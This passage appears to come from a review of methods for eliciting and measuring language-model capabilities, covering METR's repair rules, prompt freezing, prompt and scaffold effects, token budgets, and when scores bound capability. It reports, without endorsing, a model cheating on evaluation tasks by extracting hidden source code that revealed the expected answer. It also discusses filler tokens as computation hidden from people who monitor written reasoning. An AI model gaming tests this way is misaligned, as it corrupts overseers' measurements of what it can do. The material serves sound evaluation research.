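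The guidelines also give a stopping rule. The evaluator must first fix or patch over every spurious failure found on the development tasks. Development can then end when the evaluator has addressed all the major types of failure, or has addressed the five largest causes and found that new ones appear as the old ones go away. The second condition keeps development from continuing indefinitely, but it leaves some fixable failures in place. How many remain can vary, since five causes might account for 90% of failures on one suite and 30% on another.

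METR lists several warning signs for the test run. A much lower score than in development suggests that the evaluator has overfitted the setup, especially if the agent also fails in different ways. In that case, METR recommends running a less specialised version of the agent to see whether the overfitting lowered the test score. After elicitation, the agent should at least score above the baseline. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and widely varying scores on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest a problem with the task or the setup.

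Comparing test scores with development scores gives weak evidence when there are few items. A fall from 80% on 40 development items to 70% on 200 test items is only 1.4 standard errors, and some fall is normal after choosing among prompt versions. A change in the types of failure is easier to interpret. If refusals were absent in development but make up a third of the failures in the test, the prompt has a fault regardless of the scores.

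An outside reviewer can check the work by reading the test transcripts. Each failed run should have a written explanation. Any failure the evaluator leaves unfixed should be a real failure, a tradeoff, or one of a few exceptions, such as a type of failure that did not appear during development.

When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation using them or shown experimentally that the three categories are distinct, and it calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Whether a failure counts as spurious or real also depends on what seems easy to fix, which changes as elicitation methods improve.

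### Repairs after the test has begun

Fixing spurious failures during the test is in tension with freezing the setup, which is meant to prevent anything the evaluator learns from the test items from affecting the score. But a small development set will miss some faults. If a fault affects 2% of items, there is a 45% chance that none of 40 development items will show it, while a test of 200 items will contain about four cases. Leaving those failures uncorrected makes the score understate what the model can do.

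METR's guidelines allow three ways to handle a fault. The evaluator can fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue from the same point, or count the run as a success. The last option is the most generous. In the arithmetic case, counting the truncated and refused answers as successes would have given a score of 33, but the model scored 31 when it answered those problems.

METR wrote the guidelines for tests of dangerous capabilities, in which a developer gains from a low score, so under them reruns and exclusions should never reduce the total. Overturning a success requires a clear bug or evidence from new human attempts that the task has become easier, which is a stricter standard than the one for overturning a failure. A company advertising its model has the opposite incentive and would benefit from a rule that lets evaluators turn failures into successes but rarely the reverse.

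Checking only the answers marked wrong biases the score upward, even if every correction is right. Suppose the parser marks 150 of 200 test answers correct under a frozen prompt. The evaluator reads the 50 failures, finds six correct answers that the parser missed, and reports 156, or 78%. If the parser also accepted four wrong answers among the 150, the correct figure is 152, or 76%.

The procedure in the guidelines is also slow. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete this level of elicitation within a month, and warned that detecting and fixing failures during the test might take a lot of labour. Outside evaluators often have less time. In September 2026, for example, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks.

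METR's later practice relies more on development. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. During the test, they restart runs if the infrastructure breaks, and they may have to repair a task. Afterwards, they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

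The result is a "50% time horizon", the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Evaluations since 2025 show how much repairs and later judgements can change this figure.

In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Staff had read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something the agent lacked. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its result and reported the higher one as a check, calling the procedure "highly biased" because it had investigated only failures. Under a strict reading of the 2024 guidelines, the main result would have included this correction. Excluding the tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by 28% too, so it hardly affected the comparison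 between the models.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a parser fault like the one in the arithmetic case. The marking code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and the researcher re-marked those runs after the test. A review of tasks on which two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, had done much worse than METR's own revealed the fault. The review could only help the commercial scaffolds, since it did not look for correct answers wrongly rejected from METR's scaffolds. The commercial scaffolds still showed no significant advantage, which makes the result more convincing. The researcher also raised the token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary estimate.

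Deciding which successes to count can matter far more. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is the usual rule, and over 270 hours when it counted as success. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often models cheat, so an evaluator who edits a prompt to raise the score should check that the added successes are genuine.

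These cases suggest that an evaluator can correct some errors after freezing the prompt and still keep most of the value of freezing. The evaluator can re-mark saved outputs, applying the same rule to successes and failures, and rerun crashes without changing what the model saw. The results should include both the frozen and corrected scores. If the evaluator changes the prompt itself, they have used the test items for development and need new ones to get a clean score.

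### Checklists, records and preregistration

The AI Security Institute's official checklist covers much of the same procedure with different emphases. It treats elicitation as an experiment, with a baseline, a chosen type of analysis and a pilot study. It requires researchers to prevent data leakage, fix "egregious failures" and try every prompting technique that could help, including chain of thought. Researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The Institute describes the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

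NIST released its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. Its practices are voluntary. NIST also asked readers which practices were established and which were still emerging, so the draft is better evidence of where opinion was heading than of a settled standard. The Network's guidance, published that July, still cites the initial public draft.

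The Network builds on three of the draft's principles: results should support comparisons between models or over time (comparability), test conditions should resemble real use (external validity), and thoroughness should be balanced against money and labour (cost control). These principles can conflict with the goal of finding out what a model can do. Exhausting every useful technique, as the AI Security Institute recommends, is expensive, and using the best prompt for one model may make it harder to compare with another. An evaluator has to choose between these aims when setting the objective.

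Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should document what they changed in each iteration, why they changed it, and how the results differed. They should also keep a record of the settings they rejected and explain their final choice. They should label each log as debugging, development or final test, and record the model version, the provider and the exact version of the code.

Readers can use these records to check the results as well as to repeat the test. If the log lists 40 versions of the prompt for one model and two for the other, the comparison probably favours the first model. If it lists three runs labelled as final tests, the reader can ask why the results include only one of them. Neither check works if the evaluator writes the log from memory afterwards, so it is better to have software record every run.

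The Network also regards preregistration as best practice. Evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model. They can't preregister a prompt they haven't written yet, but they can commit to the objective, how they will split the data, the number of prompt versions they will try, the stopping rule, the main measure and how they will handle errors. These commitments remove most of their freedom to reinterpret the outcome while still letting them develop the prompt.

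Like METR, the Network allows some repairs, and it describes debugging as continuing while the evaluation runs. Evaluators who find a fault should document it, decide whether to rerun the affected part and record what they did. The Network does not adopt METR's rule that every spurious failure in the test needs a fix.

### AGIBenchmark's documented freeze

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) document a freeze in unusual detail. Their benchmark has 24 invented office, household and technical tasks, such as rebooking a train journey or matching invoices to orders. They ran 15 open-weight models on these tasks under several conditions, for 1,080 runs in total.

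The researchers used eight other tasks only for development. These tasks differ from the test tasks in their tools, numbers and solution structure. In the development runs, the token limits cut off successful work by models that reason by default, so on 21 November 2026, before the freeze, the researchers raised the limits to 16,384 tokens per request and 98,304 per run.

The researchers also ran the real test tasks before the freeze, with a model that was not part of the study. They looked only for defects in the code and did not inspect the scores. They found two error messages that did not explain how to correct a rejected request, and rewrote them. This is a sensible way to find faults that would not appear in the development tasks, although it meant that the test tasks slightly influenced the final setup.

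The freeze then fixed the task and scaffold code, software versions, limits and model files. The program will not start a test run if the code's fingerprints differ from the frozen ones. Any later change would require a documented reason and a new freeze, and the researchers would not combine results from before and after the change. They had recorded the main measures and comparisons on 13 November.

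The rules for exceptions leave little to judgement. If the server or the scaffold fails, the program reruns the task once with the same random seed and keeps both records. If the model writes a tool request that the server can't parse, runs out of tokens or replies with text instead of using a tool, the run still counts, unchanged, and the model gets no reminder. Under METR's guidelines, several of these would count as spurious failures and be fixed.

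The strict rules are defensible for comparing 15 models under identical conditions, but less suitable for measuring capability. With full information from the start, two models completed 22 of the 24 tasks and three completed none. Zhu and colleagues record how every run ended, so a reader can check whether a model that scored zero tried the tasks and got them wrong or kept stopping to write a message that no one would answer.

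## How much a weak prompt or setup can miss

Strict rules like AGIBenchmark's can hide abilities that a more forgiving setup would show. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. Nobody can measure it exactly, because nobody knows the best possible setup, but researchers can compare one model's scores in a weaker and a stronger setup. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the differences ranged from less than one point to more than 30.

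### A request for reasoning

Most of the gain that Aali and colleagues found over HELM's standard prompt came from asking for written reasoning, but its size depended heavily on the model:

| Model | HELM's standard prompt | Request for reasoning | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
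| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

OpenAI trained o3 Mini to reason before it answers, so it had the least to gain from being told to reason, and its best average came from a prompt without that instruction. Qwen3 4B gained almost 13 points, which put it above the standard-prompt score of Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size.

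Aali and colleagues summarise the result as an average gain of 6%, using whichever method had the highest test score for each model. Choosing methods this way introduces selection bias, but it raises the average gain by half a point at most. The gain is 6.1 points with the best method for each model, and between 5.6 and 6.0 points if all six models use the same one of the three methods that ask for reasoning. The bias is small because the three methods scored almost the same and each model answered more than 5,000 questions.

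Their finding about rankings involved more selection, because they chose the best prompt for each model on each benchmark separately. Compared with HELM's standard prompt, this changed the order of the six models on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of the changes are too small to trust. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculations from patient notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved ahead of o3 Mini by 35.3% to 34.7%, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. But the count of five doesn't depend on this selection, because the order also changes on five benchmarks when all six models get the same request for reasoning.

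Once a prompt asked for reasoning, the rest of it mattered less. On MedCalc-Bench, Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% across three prompts that did not ask for reasoning, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. It averaged 21.7% across matching prompts that did, with a standard deviation of one point. An automatic prompt search can still raise scores on other kinds of task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about its output, Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with a plain prompt, 75.3% with a request for reasoning and 78.8% with a prompt found by the MIPROv2 search.

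Even the better scores on the seven benchmarks may understate capability, because the researchers capped outputs at under 200 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a problem.

### Answer categories without definitions

A model cannot work out a convention by reasoning if the prompt never states it. For *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) collected 50 real changes to products and policies and had models recommend one of five actions for each: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. An answer was correct if it matched what actually happened. The original prompt did not define the actions, so a model had to guess, for example, how "revise" differed from "mitigate". The researchers then added a short block of definitions and ran the same models on the same cases.

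| Model | Original prompt | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 62% | 78% |

With the original prompt, the Qwen model beat all three commercial models by a statistically significant margin. When the prompt included the definitions, the differences were no longer significant, but 50 cases are too few to show that the models are equally good. The added text also discouraged hedging, so the definitions may not account for the whole gain. Claude Opus 4.8 helped assign the correct answers, which is a reason for caution about its scores.

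On 11 of the cases, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 73% with the original prompt. With a generic instruction it scored 0%, because it replied with action names outside the permitted five.

### Repeated questions and filler text

Evaluators sometimes forbid written reasoning because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need to know how much it can work out without writing anything down. A plain prompt can understate this ability too, even when the question is clear.

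Repeating the prompt can raise a model's score. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, so when a question follows a list, the model processes the list without the question. If the whole prompt appears twice, the model processes the second copy of the list with the question already in its input. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on a task that lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score from 21.3% to 97.3%.

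Leviathan and colleagues designed that task to show the effect, but repetition also helped on ordinary benchmarks. Across seven models, it significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. Their significance threshold was lenient (*p* below 0.1), but chance alone would have produced only about three or four improvements and as many losses. When they asked the models to think step by step, the benefit mostly disappeared, with five improvements, one loss and 22 ties. They point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway.

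Repeating only part of the prompt may not be enough to raise scores. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier (2024) repeated just the question on three question-answering datasets and found neither a gain nor a loss.

Another remedy is filler, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. Filler carries no information, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute before it has to answer. *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested newer models on generated arithmetic problems, with ten exemplars and no written reasoning:

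| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | Problem once, then a count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 15 points from repetition and lost 21 from filler. Greenblatt had chosen the amounts of both using Claude models, so they may have been a poor fit for Gemini. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, either method raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, it solved 90.6%, so repetition and filler recover only a small part of the score lost by banning reasoning.

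Filler hardly helped DeepSeek V3 in Greenblatt's test, but it did help in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), which used five exemplars that also contained filler. Filler raised the model's score from 31.1% to 61.0% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. When the model had to recall two facts and add them, the score rose only from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler placed before the question did not help.

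Brauer and colleagues also checked that the model was using the filler positions. They copied the model's stored internal values at those positions from one question into its run on another. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave the first question's answer outright. The filler positions therefore hold part of the calculation, so the gains are hard to dismiss as a formatting effect.

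These effects are difficult to predict. A method that fails on one task may double the score on another, as it nearly did for DeepSeek V3, so trying filler once is a poor test of what a model can do without written reasoning.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its prompt. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches, reading files and several steps of work. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking about the next step and using a tool. In the second, the same model plans, acts and rates the progress in three separate roles. In the third, the model writes a full plan without using tools and then carries it out. Five models each attempted every question three times in every scaffold.

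The table shows the difference between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds on the 86 harder questions. A fault in Anthropic's interface ended many Claude runs early, mostly in the two more structured scaffolds, so Starace calculated the difference both with and without those runs.

| Model | Lost runs count as failures | Lost runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
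| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

Starace emphasises the 28-point gain for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. The gain is 28 points if the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others, and 14 if they would all have failed. The true gain is probably somewhere in between, which is still large.

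The cause is less clear. ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had identical tools. Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well in those two, so the tools could explain its gain as easily as the division of labour. Starace also switched reasoning off for every model to control costs. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may have restored some of that reasoning, and the differences might be smaller with reasoning on.

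More structure did not always help. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% with a scaffold that made it plan first and then act, 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. This plan-first scaffold was the best one for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder questions, where the model scored 86.0%. Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions when the lost runs were excluded, but on the harder questions the strongest Claude model depended on the scaffold as much as the weakest.

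### Token budgets

In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published tests of how much token limits matter for hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with a tool that condensed earlier work to fit the context window. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

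Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. In symbols, for a budget of *T* tokens per attempt,

$$\text{success rate}(T) \approx a + b \log_2 T$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is about 4.3 doublings, so it adds 4.3*b*. Adding the same amount again would take a billion tokens. The pattern has to stop before the success rate reaches 100%, but AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. The expense was tolerable for a single attempt, at around $10 on average and under $60 at most with 50 million tokens. It adds up because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

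A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so models reach a fixed limit on the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. The limit also greatly affects a model's time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task at which the model has an 80% chance of success. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Because newer models made better use of the extra tokens, the lower limit also made progress over the past year look slower than it was.

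These results don't carry over to every benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the budget on seven benchmarks. For the five outside cybersecurity, they compared the results with what published evaluations usually allow:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
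| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The figures are compatible, so an estimate of what a low budget misses is meaningful only if it states the budget. HealthBench, by contrast, had a small budget and still gained almost nothing.

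The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to interpret, because models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and an attempt counted as successful if any of them was right. In half of the attempts, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it, and some of the gain must come from extra guesses. Repeated tries are realistic in a hacking task, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but someone with a hard chemistry question would have to decide which of the model's answers to believe. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because it rests on only 12 problems.

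### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts models in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal, and it has produced some of the widest differences between setups for one model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, or scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness.

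The pattern recurred with the next version in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter from the provider. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models | Difference |
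|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness alone in its headline. That would be fair if the harness contained solutions or hints about particular environments. If it only manages the model's memory and use of tools, the model is still solving the puzzles, and the standard setup's 62.7% understates what it can do with the harness. The standard setup is still useful for comparing versions, because it shows a rise of almost eight points, while the adapted setup has no room left to show an improvement. A score from OpenAI's harness can't fairly be compared with another company's score from the standard setup.

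### Settings missing from published papers

A reader can allow for a weak setup only if the paper describes it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how often papers do. It identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models, many of them in fields such as medicine and law. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general from evidence on particular models in particular setups.

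Gringras and Salahshoor's best-known finding is that the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of the test, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers did not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful in general, but the difference suggests that the larger figure depends a good deal on the estimated dates. Both figures reflect the choice of model rather than weak prompting, because they would stay the same if every paper had used the best possible prompt.

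Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how weaknesses could combine. If nine features of a setup each preserve 90% of a model's performance, all nine together preserve only 39%. They acknowledge that this assumes the losses are independent. The results of Aali and colleagues give reason to doubt that assumption, because asking for reasoning removed most of the difference that better instructions and exemplars might otherwise have made. A paper with several weak settings has probably understated its model's capability, but nobody can work out by how much from a list of the settings.

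### One prompt for all models, or the best for each

If prompts matter this much, an evaluator comparing several models must decide whether to give them all the same prompt. Liang and colleagues, who created HELM, chose simple prompts for every model. As Aali and colleagues quote them, they wanted to steer development "towards generic language interfaces" that don't need "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that works only with special wording is less useful to most people, and its lower score is a correct result. A common prompt also takes little work, and anyone can rerun the test.

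When evaluators tune a prompt for each model, the result depends on how much effort they put in, and equal effort is hard to arrange. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did lighter work on the rest. Aali and colleagues warn that findings like theirs could encourage companies to game leaderboards unless evaluators standardise the kinds of prompt they allow, publish how much they searched for prompts, or summarise results over several prompts.

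The argument against a common prompt is that it tends to favour the model its author developed it on. Khedar and colleagues gave every model the same original prompt, but the comparison was still misleading because the missing definitions lowered some models' scores by twice as many points as others'. Giving every model the same prompt also has little value for someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack, since an attacker will use whatever works.

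The data from Aali and colleagues make it possible to try both approaches on the same two models:

| Benchmark | Model | HELM's prompt for both | Request for reasoning for both | Best method for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 79.7% | 80.6% |
| | o3 Mini | 77.1% | 76.2% | 78.4% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.0% | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| | o3 Mini | 57.6% | 66.4% | 68.4% |
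| Average of all seven | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| | o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |

On average, o3 Mini leads by 6.1 points with HELM's prompt, 3.3 with a common request for reasoning and 3.4 with the best method for each model. Replacing a poor common prompt with a good one changed the lead far more than tailoring the prompt to each model did. For short questions like these, the choice between a common prompt and tailored ones may therefore matter less than it seems, as long as the common prompt lets the models reason. The scores in the last column are also slightly inflated, because the methods were chosen by their test scores.

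The choice of setup matters more for agents. In Starace's experiment, no single scaffold would have suited both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice between a standard and an adapted harness changes the scores of OpenAI's models by about 30 points.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that whether every model should get the same prompt depends on the objective. Marking should always be the same for all models, but prompts can differ when the goal is to measure capability, because a prompt that suits a model badly "tells you little about what that model could do". The Network also prefers realistic test conditions, which can be a reason not to use the highest-scoring prompt. A company that plans to put a new model behind an existing customer service prompt should test it with that prompt, even if the model would score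 higher with another.

This advice is sensible for an evaluator with one objective. It is harder to apply to a public leaderboard, because some readers use it to choose a product and others to judge how far the technology has advanced. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of token budgets, giving every model the same budget at each point. This keeps the comparison fair and shows whether scores are still rising as the budget grows. They add that a shared setup may still understate what some models can do.

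Evaluators can do something similar with prompts by running the same search for every model, with the same development items and the same number of candidates. Each model then gets its own prompt, chosen with equal effort. But the search may suit some models better than others. The MIPROv2 search lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro by eight points and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by more than four. Publishing the common-prompt score beside the tuned one would let readers see when the search had lowered a model's score.

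## When a benchmark score is a lower bound on capability

When an evaluator publishes both a tuned-prompt score and a common-prompt score, the higher one is usually the better guide to capability. A model that scored 75% with one prompt can apparently do at least that well, even if it scored 61% with another. This inference is often reasonable, but it depends on assumptions about the prompt, the items and the marking. If one of them is false, the score can exceed the model's capability instead of being a lower bound on it.

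### The argument

Let Π be the set of prompts that the evaluation allows, where a "prompt" includes the tools, token budget and other settings that go with it. Let *A*(π) be the expected score of prompt π on new items of the kind the benchmark contains. The model's capability, relative to Π, is the best expected score that any allowed prompt reaches:

$$C = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} A(\pi)$$

The evaluator freezes one prompt, *f*, and runs it on the test to get a score *S*. Three premises connect *S* to *C*:

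1. The frozen prompt belongs to Π.
2. The test items are fresh, meaning that they influenced neither the model's training nor the choice of prompt.
3. The scoring is sound, so the model gets a mark only for doing what the benchmark is meant to test.

It follows that

$$E[S] = A(f) \le C$$

The equality holds because a score on fresh items is right on average. The inequality holds because *f* is one of the allowed prompts, and none can beat the best one. The bound is true even if *f* is a bad prompt, but it is then too low to be of much use.

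The shortfall has two parts. Let *t* be the prompt that the same search would have found if its development items had been of the test's own kind. Then

$$C - A(f) = \underbrace{C - A(t)}_{\text{search loss}} + \underbrace{A(t) - A(f)}_{\text{transfer loss}}$$

In the earlier example about prices, the transfer loss was 14 points. The prompt tuned on similar problems scored 75%, so if the best allowed prompt would have scored 80%, the search loss was another 5 points. Unlike search loss, transfer loss can be negative, for instance when a large suite leads to a better prompt than a handful of closely matched items would.

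Trying more prompts on more development items tends to reduce search loss. But the size of the search loss remains unknown, because it also includes every improvement that nobody has thought of yet. For example, before researchers tried repeating the question, the points gained by repeating it were part of the search loss in any evaluation that would have allowed it.

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) gives a more general version that uses expected loss, where lower is better. It defines a system's capability at a given budget as the lowest expected loss among the decision rules the system can carry out within that budget. The expected loss of any rule that an evaluator has already elicited is therefore an upper bound on this minimum. To get a lower bound on the minimum, Liu has to assume that the probes are close to optimal, but evaluators searching for prompts rarely know how close theirs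 are to optimal.

### Prompts that contain the answer

Suppose someone uses a vast amount of computing to search for a prompt that makes an old model write out a proof that P ≠ NP, which would settle one of the best-known open problems in computer science. The search succeeds, but the prompt it finds already contains the proof, and the model only copies it.

A score is still formally a lower bound on capability when the prompt contains the proof that the test asks for. If Π, the set of allowed prompts, includes that prompt, the model's capability on this one-item test is 100%, but the score reflects the ability of the prompt's author rather than the model's. The evaluator has to exclude such prompts from Π, for example by requiring the same text to help across all tasks, as METR does when it decides which failures to fix. A prompt that does not contain the proof but takes more work to find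 than the proof itself would is harder to exclude. Nobody could benefit from the model's ability to prove the theorem with that prompt, so a useful definition of capability also has to limit the work allowed in searching for a prompt.

Testing a single frozen prompt on many fresh items mostly removes the concern that the prompt's author supplied the answers, because the author could not have known them. Drawing the few-shot exemplars by a fixed rule limits the author's contribution further, even if a cleverer prompt would score higher.

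A prompt can also encode answers that nobody wrote into it. If a model answers ten yes-or-no questions at random, but always the same way for the same wording, each wording has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. An evaluator who tries 1,024 wordings therefore has a 63% chance of finding at least one that scores 100%, though that wording would average 50% on new questions. This is an extreme form of selection bias, and it breaks the premise that the items are fresh, because the evaluator used them to choose the prompt.

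### Items the model has seen

How much leaked items inflate a score depends on how many the model has memorised. If a model has memorised 20 of 100 answers and can work out half of the rest, it scores 60%, although it would get only 50% on new questions.

One remedy for memorised answers is to build the test from material too recent for the model to have seen in training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, using software vulnerabilities from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. GPT-6 Astra's lead was proportionally larger than on older vulnerabilities, so memorised answers probably do not explain it.

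Answers can also leak during the test. Starace ran agents with web access on GAIA's validation questions, whose answers are public, and did not carry out a planned run on the private test set. Such leaks could inflate the 84% that Claude Opus 4.7 reached, so it may not be a lower bound on the model's capability. They would matter less for comparing the three scaffolds, since they could raise all the scores.

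### Guesses

A model that knows a fraction *k* of the answers on a multiple-choice test and guesses the rest among *m* options has an expected score of

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score 55% on average. That is a valid lower bound on the score it can get on such tests, but not on the share of questions it could answer without options. Subtracting the expected gain from guessing recovers the 40% only if the model either knows an answer or has no idea, and in practice models can often rule out some options.

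A better approach is to make guessing unlikely to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update of those models, describes a virology test in which each question has four to ten statements and the model must select all the true ones and no others. A random selection has at best about a 1 in 16 chance of being right. For another test, OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open-ended ones.

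Allowing several attempts raises the score a model can get by guessing. In OpenAI's protein-binding test, exactly one of five candidate proteins binds to the target, and the model succeeds if any of four attempts is right. OpenAI does not tell the model how many candidates bind. If it did, a model that guessed one candidate at random on each attempt would succeed on 59% of the problems, nearly twice the 30% that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.27%. Withholding the number helps prevent lucky guesses from inflating the score, but it may also cause the score to understate capability, since a model that ranks the right candidate first can still fail by naming two.

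### Flaws in the scoring

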